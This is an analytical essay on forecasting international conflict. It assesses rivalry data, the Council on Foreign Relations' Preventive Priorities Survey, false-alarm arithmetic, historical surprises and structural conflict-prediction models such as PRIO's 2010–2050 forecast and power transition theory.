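Most pairs of countries never fight, but a few fight repeatedly, and political scientists call these pairs rivals. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classify 63 as "enduring", including India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours.

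*Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008) reports that strategic rivals, pairs of states with a lasting and unusual hostility, fought on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, and in 21 of the 23 since 1945. These counts may slightly exaggerate the link between rivalry and war, because a historian who knows that two states went to war is more likely to judge that they were already rivals.

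These figures measure recall, the share of wars that a list of rivals would have caught. They don't measure how often rivals fight. Suppose 50 strategic rivalries were active in a typical year over the 60 years after 1945. That makes 21 wars in 3,000 years of rivalry, so each rivalry would have a 0.7% risk of war per year and about a 16% risk over 25 years. Nearly every war would come from the list, but most pairs on it would go 25 years without fighting one.

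War between two rival states becomes more likely as they acquire more of the four risk factors that Senese and Vasquez (2005) name in *Assessing the Steps to War*: a territorial dispute, alliances with outside powers, repeated clashes, and a military build-up by both sides. In their explanation, leaders respond to a territorial dispute by arming and seeking allies, which frightens the other side into doing the same, until one of their confrontations becomes a war.

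The evidence is strongest for territorial disputes as a warning sign of war. Slantchev's (2009) review of *The Steps to War*, the book in which Senese and Vasquez extended this work, describes a test of whether territorial disputes lead to war only because they tend to occur between neighbours. Countries that shared a border were more likely to have military disputes, but those disputes were less likely to become wars. A territorial claim raised the chance of war, especially between countries that weren't neighbours.

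Slantchev is less convinced about arms and alliances. Governments that expect a war will arm and look for allies, so these steps may be symptoms of the danger rather than its cause. That distinction matters much more to a government deciding whether to arm than to a forecaster, who can still use a symptom as a warning. Slantchev's more serious objection for forecasting is that one of the book's tests ignored the order of events in each pair's history, so a pair that armed only after a war, too late to help predict it, counted the same as one that armed before it.

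The evidence on alliances is also mixed. The book links war to a combination of alliances and arms races in the period before the Cold War. *Forecast Factors*, published on the forecasting website Metaculus, analyses the 19 wars between states since 1990 and calls multilateral alliances a strong deterrent. Both may be right about their own periods, since the alliances of 1914 were very different from NATO. A forecaster today should probably rely mainly on territory and past clashes.

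Rivalries also end. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, counts 138 that have ended since 1815. In 76 (55%) the two sides eased the hostility peacefully, in 48 one side suffered a decisive defeat or collapsed, and in 14 one side gave up the contest. Some rivalries later resume, such as that between the United States and China, which Echevarria treats as rivals from 1949 to 1972 and again since 1996. A list of flashpoints that drops every quiet rivalry will therefore sometimes drop one that is about to resume.

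### How the Preventive Priorities Survey works

Several organisations publish lists of conflicts to watch. One of the best known is the Preventive Priorities Survey, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has run every year since 2008. According to Stares's *Conflicts to Watch in 2025*, the organisers asked the public for suggestions in October 2024. The Council's specialists narrowed these to 30 "contingencies" that seemed plausible for 2025 and harmful to American interests. In November they sent the list to more than 15,000 officials, academics and other experts, and about 680 replied.

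Each respondent rated the likelihood of every contingency and its impact on the United States as high, moderate or low. Stares's *Conflicts to Watch in 2026* defines "high" likelihood as probable to highly likely, "moderate" as an even chance and "low" as improbable to highly unlikely. The organisers then used the two ratings to sort the contingencies into three priority tiers. Tier I contains those rated high on one scale and at least moderate on the other.

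The tiers therefore reflect impact as well as probability. Respondents to the 2026 survey thought an escalation of Sudan's civil war the most likely of all 30 contingencies, but it was in Tier II because they judged its impact on the United States to be low. The survey also leaves out triggers such as the death of a particular leader, on the grounds that nobody can predict them over a short period.

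### Checking the lists against events

The table compares five outbreaks with the survey from the preceding November.

| Outbreak | What the survey had listed | Likelihood and impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Violence in Kashmir renews tension and breaks the ceasefire | Moderate, moderate (Tier II) | Hit on the place and kind of trigger |
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | Escalation, including attacks on nuclear sites, deepens US involvement | High, high (Tier I) | Hit on the place and form |
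| Thailand and Cambodia, July 2025 | Nothing | None | Miss |
| US action in Venezuela, January 2026 | US operations against criminal groups escalate to direct strikes | High, high (Tier I) | Hit on the place, timing and part of the form |
| US-Israeli war on Iran, February 2026 | Renewed conflict between Iran and Israel | Moderate, high (Tier I) | Hit on the place, but the US attack was missing |

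The June 2025 entry is the most impressive because it named the parties, the targets and American involvement seven months ahead. The United States joined the "Twelve-Day War" by bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona, puts the death toll at more than a thousand.

Thailand and Cambodia were not even among the six extra concerns that respondents suggested for 2025. Yet their border dispute is about a century old, and their soldiers fought around the temple of Preah Vihear between 2008 and 2011. The dispute had two of the marks that Senese and Vasquez describe, disputed territory and repeated clashes. It also fell within the survey's focus on American interests, because Thailand is a US treaty ally and the survey's definition of "high" impact includes threats to such allies. Respondents suggested the dispute as an extra concern for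 2026, but fighting had already resumed by the time the Council published that list in December 2025.

Venezuela shows how much a successful forecast can depend on the horizon. In November 2024 respondents mentioned only unrest under its government and a new wave of refugees. A year later they ranked US strikes in Venezuela among their five gravest concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* (2025) recounts that by then American forces had been sinking alleged drug boats since September and had greatly increased their presence in the region. In early January 2026 they attacked Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The experts had read the signals correctly, but only about six weeks before the attack. Echevarria's list of American rivals would not have helped, since it includes only China, Russia and Iran.

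The Iran entry for 2026 had the opposite weakness. It covered a flashpoint that had been obvious for decades but described a war between Iran and Israel, although American bombers had struck Iran only five months earlier. Forecasters' estimates of the likelihood of a US attack changed quickly in early 2026, after the survey had closed.

Five outbreaks chosen for their prominence are a small and biased sample, so a fairer test uses every conflict between states in 2025. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists the eight in the Uppsala data. Five match entries in the 2025 survey: Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement. The war in Ukraine and the Houthi campaign were easy to name because they were already under way when the experts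 voted. Israel's fighting in Yemen matches an entry only loosely, its fighting in Syria matches only an extra concern, and the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia matches nothing in the survey.

The result would change slightly with another dataset. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global trends in armed conflict* counts six interstate conflicts in 2025, including one between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. It leaves out the Red Sea campaign and Israel's fighting in Syria and Yemen. Four of the six clearly match the survey, which listed the war in eastern Congo but didn't mention Rwanda.

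#### Warnings that came to nothing

A list also has to answer for the warnings that didn't come true. The 2025 edition had 12 contingencies in Tier I, and a strict reading of their wording gives this result for the end of that year:

| Outcome | Tier I contingencies for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Happened much as described (5) | War and humanitarian crisis in Gaza; growing violence in the West Bank; Israel and Iran; worsening violence in Haiti; political violence in the United States |
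| Happened in part (4) | Ukraine (Russia advanced, but there was no ceasefire); Lebanon (Israeli strikes continued, but the state did not collapse); Russian pressure on Georgia and Moldova; troops on the US-Mexico border (sent, but crossings fell sharply) |
| Did not happen (3) | A severe crisis over Taiwan; an armed confrontation with China in the South China Sea; a highly disruptive cyberattack on US infrastructure |

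Some of these judgements are debatable, especially the partial ones. Paul Stares, who directs the survey, is more generous. He recalled in a podcast interview, *The Risk Report for 2026* (Sierra, 2025), that about nine of the "top 10 or so" Tier I concerns had happened, though events had not always matched the exact wording but were "close enough" to the area of concern. That standard mostly tests whether the experts were looking at the right places, and it is very easy to meet for places that were already at war.

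Nobody seems to have published a formal assessment of the survey's accuracy. An outside review by HuffPost (2014) compared several lists for 2014 with that year's events. The Council's experts had correctly flagged Syria and Libya, but they had ranked unrest in Venezuela, which dominated headlines for months, as a low priority. None of the lists included Ukraine, where Russia seized Crimea, or the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. A feared clash between China and Japan over disputed islands did not happen. Eurasia Group, a consultancy, reviews its own yearly list of risks, as in GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*. That is better than no review, but the forecasters are judging their own forecasts.

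The survey could be scored if the Council asked for percentages and worded each contingency so that it clearly either happened or didn't. Many entries combine several claims. The Ukraine entry for 2025 combined Russian gains, the destruction of infrastructure, falling aid and a ceasefire favourable to Moscow, and all four happening together is much less likely than the war continuing.

### The cost of a long list

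A list of possible wars will nearly always include the next one if the list is long enough. Suppose that in a given year 10 disputes each have a 4% chance of war, another 40 each have a 1% chance, and the expected number of wars among all other pairs of countries is 0.1. The expected total is 0.9 wars.

| List | Share of wars caught | Share of entries that become wars |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 most dangerous quarrels | 44% | 4% |
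| The 50 most dangerous quarrels | 89% | 1.6% |
| Every pair of countries | 100% | 0.005% |

The longer list is less useful to a foreign ministry that can send mediators to only five places, even though it looks twice as good when judged only by whether it included the war that happened. For example, the Escola de Cultura de Pau counted 116 social and political crises in 2025 and recorded four new armed conflicts that year. Even if all four had come from a list that long, more than 96% of its entries would not have become new conflicts that year.

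Probabilities can solve this problem by showing which entries on a long list deserve attention, but the Council's ratings do this poorly. In both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, respondents gave 28 of the 30 contingencies at least an even chance. If those ratings were accurate, we should expect at least 14 to happen each year. The ratings barely separate the likely from the unlikely, so the tiers depend mostly on how much each contingency would affect the United States. A list of only ten conflicts, such as the International Crisis Group's for 2026, must omit some places where fighting will break out, though that list did include Iran, according to Middle East Eye's *From Sudan to Yemen and Gaza, Middle East wars top the list*.

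### Taiwan and Korea

Korea and Taiwan appear year after year in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey*, though neither has seen the war that people fear. The survey's page lists Korea among the main concerns in 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2023, and Stares calls North Korea one of the survey's "hardy perennials". A crisis over Taiwan was in Tier I in 2025 and 2026 and, according to Newsweek, in 2024.

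Whether the absence of a new Korean war since the 1953 armistice counts against the warnings depends on the probability forecasters gave. If the annual risk has been 1%, there was a 48% chance of getting through the 72 years to 2025 without a war, so the long peace is compatible with a real danger. If the risk had been 5% a year, that chance would have been under 3%, so a forecaster who said 5% every year almost certainly overestimated the risk.

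The Council's respondents do much worse by the same arithmetic. They rated a severe crisis over Taiwan an even chance in a single year. If that rating were correct each time, five quiet years in a row would have only a 3% chance. For 2026 they also gave an even chance to an armed confrontation in Korea involving the United States, which is hard to defend when nothing of that kind has happened there in decades. Respondents probably use "moderate" to mean "worrying" rather than a 50% chance.

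Newspapers can make such a warning look even worse by overstating it. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the survey found a "moderate" likelihood of a cross-strait war, but the Council had asked about a severe crisis, which a blockade or a collision between warships could cause without a war. A warning may also fail to come true because governments acted on it, for example by deterring the attack, but forecasters can't explain every failed warning this way.

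### Four older cases

#### 1914

Europe before the First World War had the marks of a flashpoint. Germany and France both claimed Alsace-Lorraine, Austria-Hungary and Serbia had been at odds over Bosnia since 1908, the great powers had formed rival alliances, and their armies were growing. Some observers also foresaw the scale of the war. In 1887 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would fight and lay Europe waste within three or four years. In 1890 Helmuth von Moltke, the retired chief of the German general staff, warned the Reichstag that the next war could last seven years or even thirty.

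The timing of the First World War surprised nearly everyone. The historian Niall Ferguson found that investors in London's bond market, who stood to lose heavily in a great war, showed little alarm until the last week of July 1914, about a month after the assassination in Sarajevo. They had seen earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans end without a general war. Forecasts of the form the war would take were circulating, but they had little influence on the people planning it, and many officers expected a short campaign.

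#### 1989

The weakness of communist rule in Eastern Europe was well known. People had risen against it in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and the trade union Solidarity had drawn millions of Poles in 1980 and 1981. The American diplomat George Kennan had written in 1947 that the Soviet Union might turn overnight from one of the strongest societies into one of the weakest. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in a 1970 essay whether the country would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to destroy it, but he was wrong about both the year and the cause.

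The surprise in 1989 was the speed and peacefulness of the change. Kuran, whose theory of hidden discontent fits those events well, cites a poll of East Germans taken a year after the Berlin Wall opened. Only 5% said they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. Hindsight usually makes people claim more foresight than they had, so the share who had expected it may have been below 5%. Lists of flashpoints based on rivalry between states couldn't have helped, because the conflict was between governments and their own citizens. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* compares the strategic effects of the Soviet collapse two years later with those of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argues that the study of surprise should include events that begin without an attack.

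#### 2011

United Nations reports had warned since 2002 that Arab countries were short of political freedom, good education and opportunities for women. A reader could have concluded that trouble was likely somewhere in the region, but would have had little reason to pick Tunisia. Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire there in December 2010, and the country's president fled four weeks later. On 25 January 2011, as protests began in Egypt, the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, called its government stable. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later.

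The political scientist Gregory Gause later wrote that he and other specialists had missed the uprisings because they had concentrated on explaining why Arab governments lasted so long. Their explanations, such as loyal armies and state control of the economy, had worked for decades. Tunisia's uprising was over in weeks, while Syria's became a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands. Forecasters could have foreseen the region, but not the particular countries, the timing or the scale.

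#### 2022

Russia seized Crimea and backed a war in eastern Ukraine in 2014, so the place and parties of the full invasion were known eight years before it began. The 2014 attack, however, came as a shock. A summary of research on how European governments handled surprise (Edinburgh University Press, 2022) groups it with the Arab uprisings and the rise of Islamic State as Europe's three great foreign-policy surprises of the 2010s.

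Some governments also foresaw the timing of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American officials warned their allies from November 2021 as Russian troops gathered near the border, and on 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began six days later. Many Europeans didn't believe the warnings. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, later admitted that Brussels had been reluctant to accept them, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack started.

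Those who correctly predicted the date of Russia's invasion of Ukraine were mostly wrong about what came next. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* describes how military experts misjudged Ukraine's ability to withstand the attack. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days, but the war was still going on years later. The invasion was a sudden crisis for Berlin but not for Washington, and its scale surprised both governments.

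### Why warnings don't prevent surprise

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, gave the classic account of surprise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and officials in Washington knew that war was close. Wohlstetter distinguished *signals*, the clues that point to a particular danger, from *noise*, the irrelevant or misleading clues around them. Analysts had plenty of signals about Pearl Harbor, but they had others pointing to the Philippines, Malaya and the Soviet Union. In one intercepted message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in the harbour, but Japanese agents were reporting on ships in other ports too. After an attack, it is easy to see which clues mattered and to ignore the noise.

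When attacks are rare, even a good warning signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 0.5%, and troops gather at the border before 80% of attacks but also in 5% of quiet months. In 1,000 months there will be about 5 attacks, 4 of them with troops gathering beforehand, and about 50 quiet months in which troops gather anyway. When troops gather, the chance of an attack is therefore 4 in 54, or about 7%. That is about 15 times the chance in an average month, but about 93% of the alarms are still false.

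The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that leaders who doubt or delay are more often to blame than those who collect the information. His later article *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) explains why attacks succeed even when the victim has been warned. Mobilising is expensive and may provoke the enemy, so leaders wait for certainty, which comes too late. Attackers also change their plans, so an accurate warning can look false when the predicted date passes, and repeated alarms make the next one easier to dismiss.

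Israel's experience in 1973 fits this pattern. In May its army partly mobilised, at great expense, because Egypt seemed ready to attack, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed again in the autumn, Israel's intelligence chiefs judged that they were on exercise, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Egypt may have seriously considered attacking in May, so the earlier alarm wasn't clearly a mistake, but it made the October signs easier to dismiss.

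A CIA paper on warning describes analysts' reluctance to issue warnings for fear of raising false alarms, being wrong, breaking with colleagues or annoying superiors. An analyst who warns only when nearly certain will rarely be embarrassed by a false alarm but will miss most attacks.

Betts doubted that any reform could remove the problem, because a system that is quicker to sound the alarm will produce more false alarms. Leaders can still decide in advance how likely an attack must be before they act. If putting an army on alert would prevent 50 times as much harm in an attack as the alert itself causes, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of attack is above 2%. A 7% warning therefore justifies an alert, even though about 13 out of 14 such warnings will not be followed by an attack.

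## Using structural trends to look decades ahead

Troop movements can give a few weeks' warning of a war, but they don't help a government plan for 2050. Researchers who look that far ahead instead use structural factors such as poverty, schooling, population and past conflict. They mostly study fighting within countries, which accounts for most of the world's conflicts.

Structural factors suit long horizons partly because demographers already project many of them. Everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is already alive, so a forecaster can estimate a country's adult population in that year far better than they can predict who will govern it.

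### From past data to simulated futures

Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues (2013) made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*. They classed each country in each year from 1970 to 2009 as having no conflict, minor conflict or major conflict, with 1,000 deaths a year dividing minor from major. They estimated how a country's circumstances changed its chance of moving between these categories. The invented figures below show what such estimates might look like for a group of poor countries.

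| This year | Peace next year | Minor conflict next year | Major conflict next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 96% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Minor conflict | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Major conflict | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If these chances stayed the same for decades, about 84 of every 100 such countries would be at peace in a typical year, 12 would have a minor conflict and 4 a major one. Outbreaks are rare, but once a minor conflict starts, fighting lasts about four and a half years on average.

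In the real model, the percentages differ from country to country. The method, a multinomial logit, uses equations of this form:

ln(chance of minor conflict / chance of peace) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the country, such as its infant mortality, and each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimate from past data. A weight of 0.7 means raising its factor by one unit doubles the ratio of the two chances. A similar equation covers major conflict. The factors were population size, infant mortality (a stand-in for poverty), education, the share of young people, oil production, ethnic make-up, the country's own past conflicts and conditions in neighbouring countries.

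PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*, the project's web page, describes how the researchers turned these estimates into a forecast:

1. They took projections of population, infant mortality and education up to 2050 from the United Nations and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria.
2. They calculated each country's chance of conflict in the first year and drew the outcome at random, like rolling a weighted die.
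3. They updated the facts. A country that drew a conflict now had a recent war in its history, and its neighbours had a war next door, so all of them faced a higher risk the following year.
4. They repeated this for every year to 2050, and then ran the whole history again many times.

If 300 out of 1,000 simulated histories have a country in conflict in 2040, its forecast probability of conflict for that year is 30%. Averaging these probabilities over all countries gives the forecast share of countries in conflict.

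The updating in step 3 matters because one war makes others more likely. In *Evaluating the scope and intensity of the conflict trap*, Hegre, Nygård and Ræder (2017) identify four ways this happens: a conflict can continue, restart after a peace, escalate, or spread to another country. They argue that earlier studies underestimated the effect by looking at only one of these at a time.

The 2013 simulation also left out the feedback from war to education and infant mortality. War closes schools and hospitals, but the researchers used the same projections whether or not a simulated country had been at war. A simulated war therefore did less lasting damage than a real one would. The team planned to relax this assumption later.

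### The forecast for 2010 to 2050

Hegre and colleagues forecast that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. They expected the steepest decline in Western Asia and North Africa and a less certain one in sub-Saharan Africa. Even pessimistic projections of schooling and infant mortality produced a clear decline. *Peace on Earth?*, a policy brief by Hegre and Nygård (2014), concluded that the world should continue to grow more peaceful.

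The invented table shows how social progress could have such a large effect. If better schools and healthcare halved a country's annual chance of conflict breaking out, from 4% to 2%, the share of countries in conflict would eventually fall from 16% to 9%, even if wars were as hard to end as before.

The researchers first tested the model on the past by estimating its weights from data for 1970 to 2000 and forecasting which countries would be in conflict in 2007 to 2009. The AUC was 0.937, indicating excellent discrimination. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, then tested real forecasts by comparing the published probabilities for 2010 to 2018 with what had happened. The table combines results from the original test with those in PRIO's summary of the later one. The false-alarm columns give the share of peaceful cases that received a warning.

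| Forecast that counts as a warning | Conflicts caught, 2007–2009 | False alarms, 2007–2009 | Conflicts caught, 2010–2018 | False alarms, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 63% | 3.0% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 30% or more | 79% | 8.5% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |

The model caught fewer conflicts and raised fewer false alarms than the original test had suggested. We would expect both if its probabilities were generally too low, because fewer countries would then cross either threshold. If about 15% of countries were in conflict, as in 2009, nearly four in five warnings at the 30% threshold were correct.

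The model distinguished countries that had some conflict in those years from countries that had none. It gave high probabilities to most of the minor conflicts that later passed 1,000 deaths a year, such as those in Niger and the Central African Republic, and it correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. But many of the conflicts it predicted were already under way in 2009, and a forecaster who assumed they would continue would have predicted many of them too.

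The model was much worse at forecasting when a war would start, and it missed the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011. Both followed the Arab uprisings, and the model had no variable for political upheaval. It also did worse on low-level conflict than on major conflict, probably in part because a small insurgency can cross the 25-death threshold one year and drop below it the next with little real change in the fighting.

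The meaning of such a probability depends on what the model counts as a conflict. The model gave the United States about a 10% chance of conflict in each year from 2010, far higher than for many European countries. That figure includes conflicts much smaller than a full civil war, because the model counts those with as few as 25 deaths. The Uppsala data also record the American campaign against al-Qaida as a conflict over the government of the United States, although nearly all the fighting took place abroad. This may have raised the figure.

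### The forecast against the record to 2025

The forecast decline has not happened. Rustad counts 35 countries with a state-based conflict in 2025, about 18% of the United Nations' members. If the share had fallen steadily from 15% in 2009 to the forecast 7% in 2050, it would have been about 12% in 2025, or 23 countries. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecast, which covered only internal conflicts, because some of the 35 may be on the list only for a war between states. But 12 countries would have to drop out to match the forecast, and several countries that fought another state in 2025, such as India, Pakistan and Syria, also had internal conflicts.

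The regional forecast was less accurate. Hegre and colleagues had expected one of the strongest declines in the Middle East, but according to PRIO, the region had more state-based conflicts in 2025 than in any other year on record. Asia had its highest number since the mid-1990s. In their 2021 check, the researchers had already found that the model missed important regional shifts.

The forecast failed mostly because conflict became more common even as health and schooling improved. Infant mortality has kept falling worldwide since 2010 and more children go to school, much as the demographers expected, so bad projections of these trends probably aren't the main reason.

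The number of conflicts has also risen faster than the number of countries in conflict. Rustad's report for 2024 counted 61 conflicts in 36 countries. A year later there were 65 in 35 countries, so the newest conflicts were mostly in places already at war. A model that predicts only whether each country is in conflict can't show a second or third rebellion in the same country.

Rustad called the 2024 figures "a structural shift" rather than a spike. That may be right, but the decline before 2010 also looked like a lasting trend to the people who studied it most closely. The forecast of 7% for 2050 could still come true, but in 2026 it would be hard to defend as the central estimate without a reason to expect the recent rise to reverse.

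### A model of political instability

The other influential structural model had a much shorter horizon. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reports research for a CIA-funded task force that tried to identify which stable countries would become unstable two years later. "Instability" covered civil wars, genocides, state collapse and large shifts away from democracy, but not peaceful transitions to democracy. The researchers found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, or about 1.9 for every 100 country-years (one country over one year).

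Because the events were so rare, they borrowed a method that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. They took 117 onsets with usable data and matched each with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable at the time. Then they looked for differences between the two groups two years before the onset. Four factors were enough:

- **Type of government.** The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where rival groups compete in real elections but treat politics as winner-take-all.
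- **Infant mortality.** Countries three-quarters of the way up the world ranking had nearly seven times the odds of instability of those a quarter of the way up.
- **Conflict in at least four neighbouring countries.** This multiplied the odds by 22.
- **State discrimination against a minority.** This roughly doubled the odds of instability and tripled the odds of civil war.

A factional partial democracy had about 37 times the odds of instability of a full autocracy. If a full autocracy had a 0.3% chance of instability in a given year, it would have a 10% chance as a factional partial democracy. But the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 13.5 to 101, which would put that chance between 4% and 23%.

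The political scientist James Vreeland objected that factionalism was coded partly on the basis of low-level violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. To test this, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and civil violence, and the effect of government type hardly changed. Income, oil exports, ethnic diversity and inequality added nothing significant once the four factors were in the model.

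The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. In a tougher test, the researchers ranked the world's stable countries by risk each year from 1995 to 2004, using only data an analyst would have had at the time. Of the 21 onsets in those years, 18 occurred in the highest-risk fifth of countries.

| Group, 1995–2004 | Country-years | Onsets two years after the data | Rate |
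|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 251 | 18 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 995 | 3 | 0.3% |

The ranking was excellent, since an onset was about 24 times as common in the top group. But 233 of the 251 warnings were false alarms in the year they covered, so the "80% accuracy" in the paper's abstract doesn't mean that 80% of warnings came true.

Those false alarms look less bad over a longer period. The riskiest tenth of countries had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11% a year. A country that stayed at that risk would have a 45% chance of an onset within five years and a 70% chance within ten. The researchers estimate similar chances for countries that enter the top tenth, at almost half within five years and nearly 70% within ten.

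The model's accuracy fell only to 75% with data from four years before the onset. This is encouraging, but four years is much shorter than 30. A country's type of government can also change overnight in a coup, so anyone using this model for 2050 would first have to forecast which countries will be factional partial democracies by then.

### What happens when the causes change

Bowlsby and colleagues reassessed this model over different periods and concluded that the causes of instability shift. The model's predictive power varied a great deal, peaking in 1995 to 2004 and becoming relatively poor in the years that followed. The original test by Goldstone and colleagues was honest, but it happened to cover that peak decade.

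Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone didn't explain the decline, even though the uprisings broke out in autocracies and the model placed the greatest risk in partial democracies. They found similar problems with the model of Hegre and colleagues and with another that forecasts nonviolent uprisings. The difficulty therefore seems to affect structural models in general, though the 2021 check shows that a model can lose accuracy and still be useful.

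The invented table from earlier shows how a change in causes can affect a 30-year projection. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects social progress to halve the chances of an outbreak, and so forecasts that the share of countries in conflict will fall from 16% to 9%. Then foreign governments begin to arm rebels more often, and wars become harder to end. The chance of a conflict ending in a given year drops from 25% to 15% for minor conflicts and from 10% to 5% for major ones. The share in conflict settles at 14%, so most of the expected decline disappears, even though the forecaster was right about social progress and its effect on outbreaks.

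One year after the change, the forecast is only 1.4 percentage points too low, because most countries are still in the state they started in. The error eventually grows to more than 5 points as the longer wars accumulate. A model can therefore perform well in a two-year test and still be badly wrong over 30 years.

Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem, because every simulation uses weights estimated from the same historical data. PRIO allowed for uncertainty about which factors belonged in the model, but every version was still fitted to data from before 2010. The errors also don't cancel out across countries when wars become harder to end everywhere.

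A forecaster can fit the same model to different periods, such as 1970 to 1989 and 1990 to 2009, and compare the forecasts for 2050 to see roughly how much they depend on the period chosen. If one version gives 7% and the other 14%, the forecast range should be wider than 7% to 14%, because the next 25 years may differ from both periods.

### Whether structural factors predict how deadly a conflict will be

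Structural models mostly forecast whether a country will have a conflict. A study of Africa suggests that common indicators are poor guides to how large a conflict will become. In *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) grouped about a million violent events from 1997 to 2024 into chains. They put two events in the same chain if they happened close together and violence in one place had helped to predict violence in the other.

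They then described 5,659 chains using 22 indicators of climate, geography, roads and electricity, wealth, population and ethnic make-up. An algorithm sorted the chains into three types without being given the usual labels, such as "civil war". "Major unrest", such as the Boko Haram insurgency, spreads through densely populated, well-connected areas. "Local conflicts" mostly stay within one country and last for months. "Sporadic and spillover events" are small and happen mainly in poor, thinly populated places.

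Knowing a conflict's type didn't improve predictions of its death toll or duration, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers attribute this to the weak statistical link between the indicators and a conflict's size. Complexity Science Hub's *Data-Driven Analysis Reveals Three Archetypes of Armed Conflicts* (2026) quoted Kushwaha's warning about "the risks of overconfidence in predictive models" when the final version appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*.

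The researchers left out infant mortality, one of the strongest factors in both national models, because few datasets cover it in enough local detail, and their indicators cover only 2000 to 2015. Because of these limits, the study doesn't contradict the evidence that structural factors can rank countries by risk. But it is consistent with the very wide range of death tolls that Clauset and colleagues simulated for future civil wars. Planners should estimate the chance of a war separately from its likely size, and should be much less confident about the size.

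### Shifting power and war between great powers

The balance of power has attracted more attention than any other structural factor in wars between great powers. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the international order catches up with the state that leads it. According to this argument, which became known as power transition theory, a large gap in power is safe because the weaker side can't win and the stronger side has no need to fight. This contradicts the common view that an even balance keeps the peace.

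Power transition theory gives a condition for war rather than a date. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980) and found that the major powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, but that about half of the overtakings passed without war. Organski had first expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but the study found that the wars came afterwards.

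Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, brought a similar idea to a wide audience in *Destined for War* (2017). He called it the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany with Britain and France since the 1990s. Allison argued from this pattern that war between the United States and China was more likely than people recognised but not inevitable.

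Critics dispute the cases. The political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out that Germany had overtaken Britain in industrial strength by 1900, and that German fear of a rising Russia was also a cause of the war in 1914. Japan's economy was a fraction of the size of America's when it attacked Pearl Harbor, so it was not close to displacing the United States. The historian Donald Kagan doubted that Athenian power was still growing when its war with Sparta began.

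Changing a few cases changes the rate of war considerably. If three of the 12 wars don't belong on the list, the rate falls from 12 in 16, or 75%, to 9 in 13, or 69%. If the list also omits eight peaceful transitions, the rate is 9 in 21, or 43%. Even if every case is correct, 16 cases are so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 93%. The cases also overlap, since Germany appears in four of them. Neither of the two cases since 1945 led to war, but two cases are too few to show whether nuclear weapons made the difference.

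Even if 75% is correct, we need to know how long a transition lasts to turn it into a forecast for the next 25 years. If the danger lasts 50 years, 75% works out to a 2.7% chance of war each year and a 50% chance over 25 years. If it lasts 100 years, the chances are 1.4% and 29%. Allison's cases range from a few decades to well over a century, so they don't show which length to use. Either way, the chance of war in a particular year, such as 2035, would be below 3%.

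The date when China's economy overtakes America's is uncertain. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's economy passed America's in the 2010s, but it is still smaller at market exchange rates. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, forecast in 2020 that China would overtake the United States by that measure in 2028, and two years later it moved the date to 2036.

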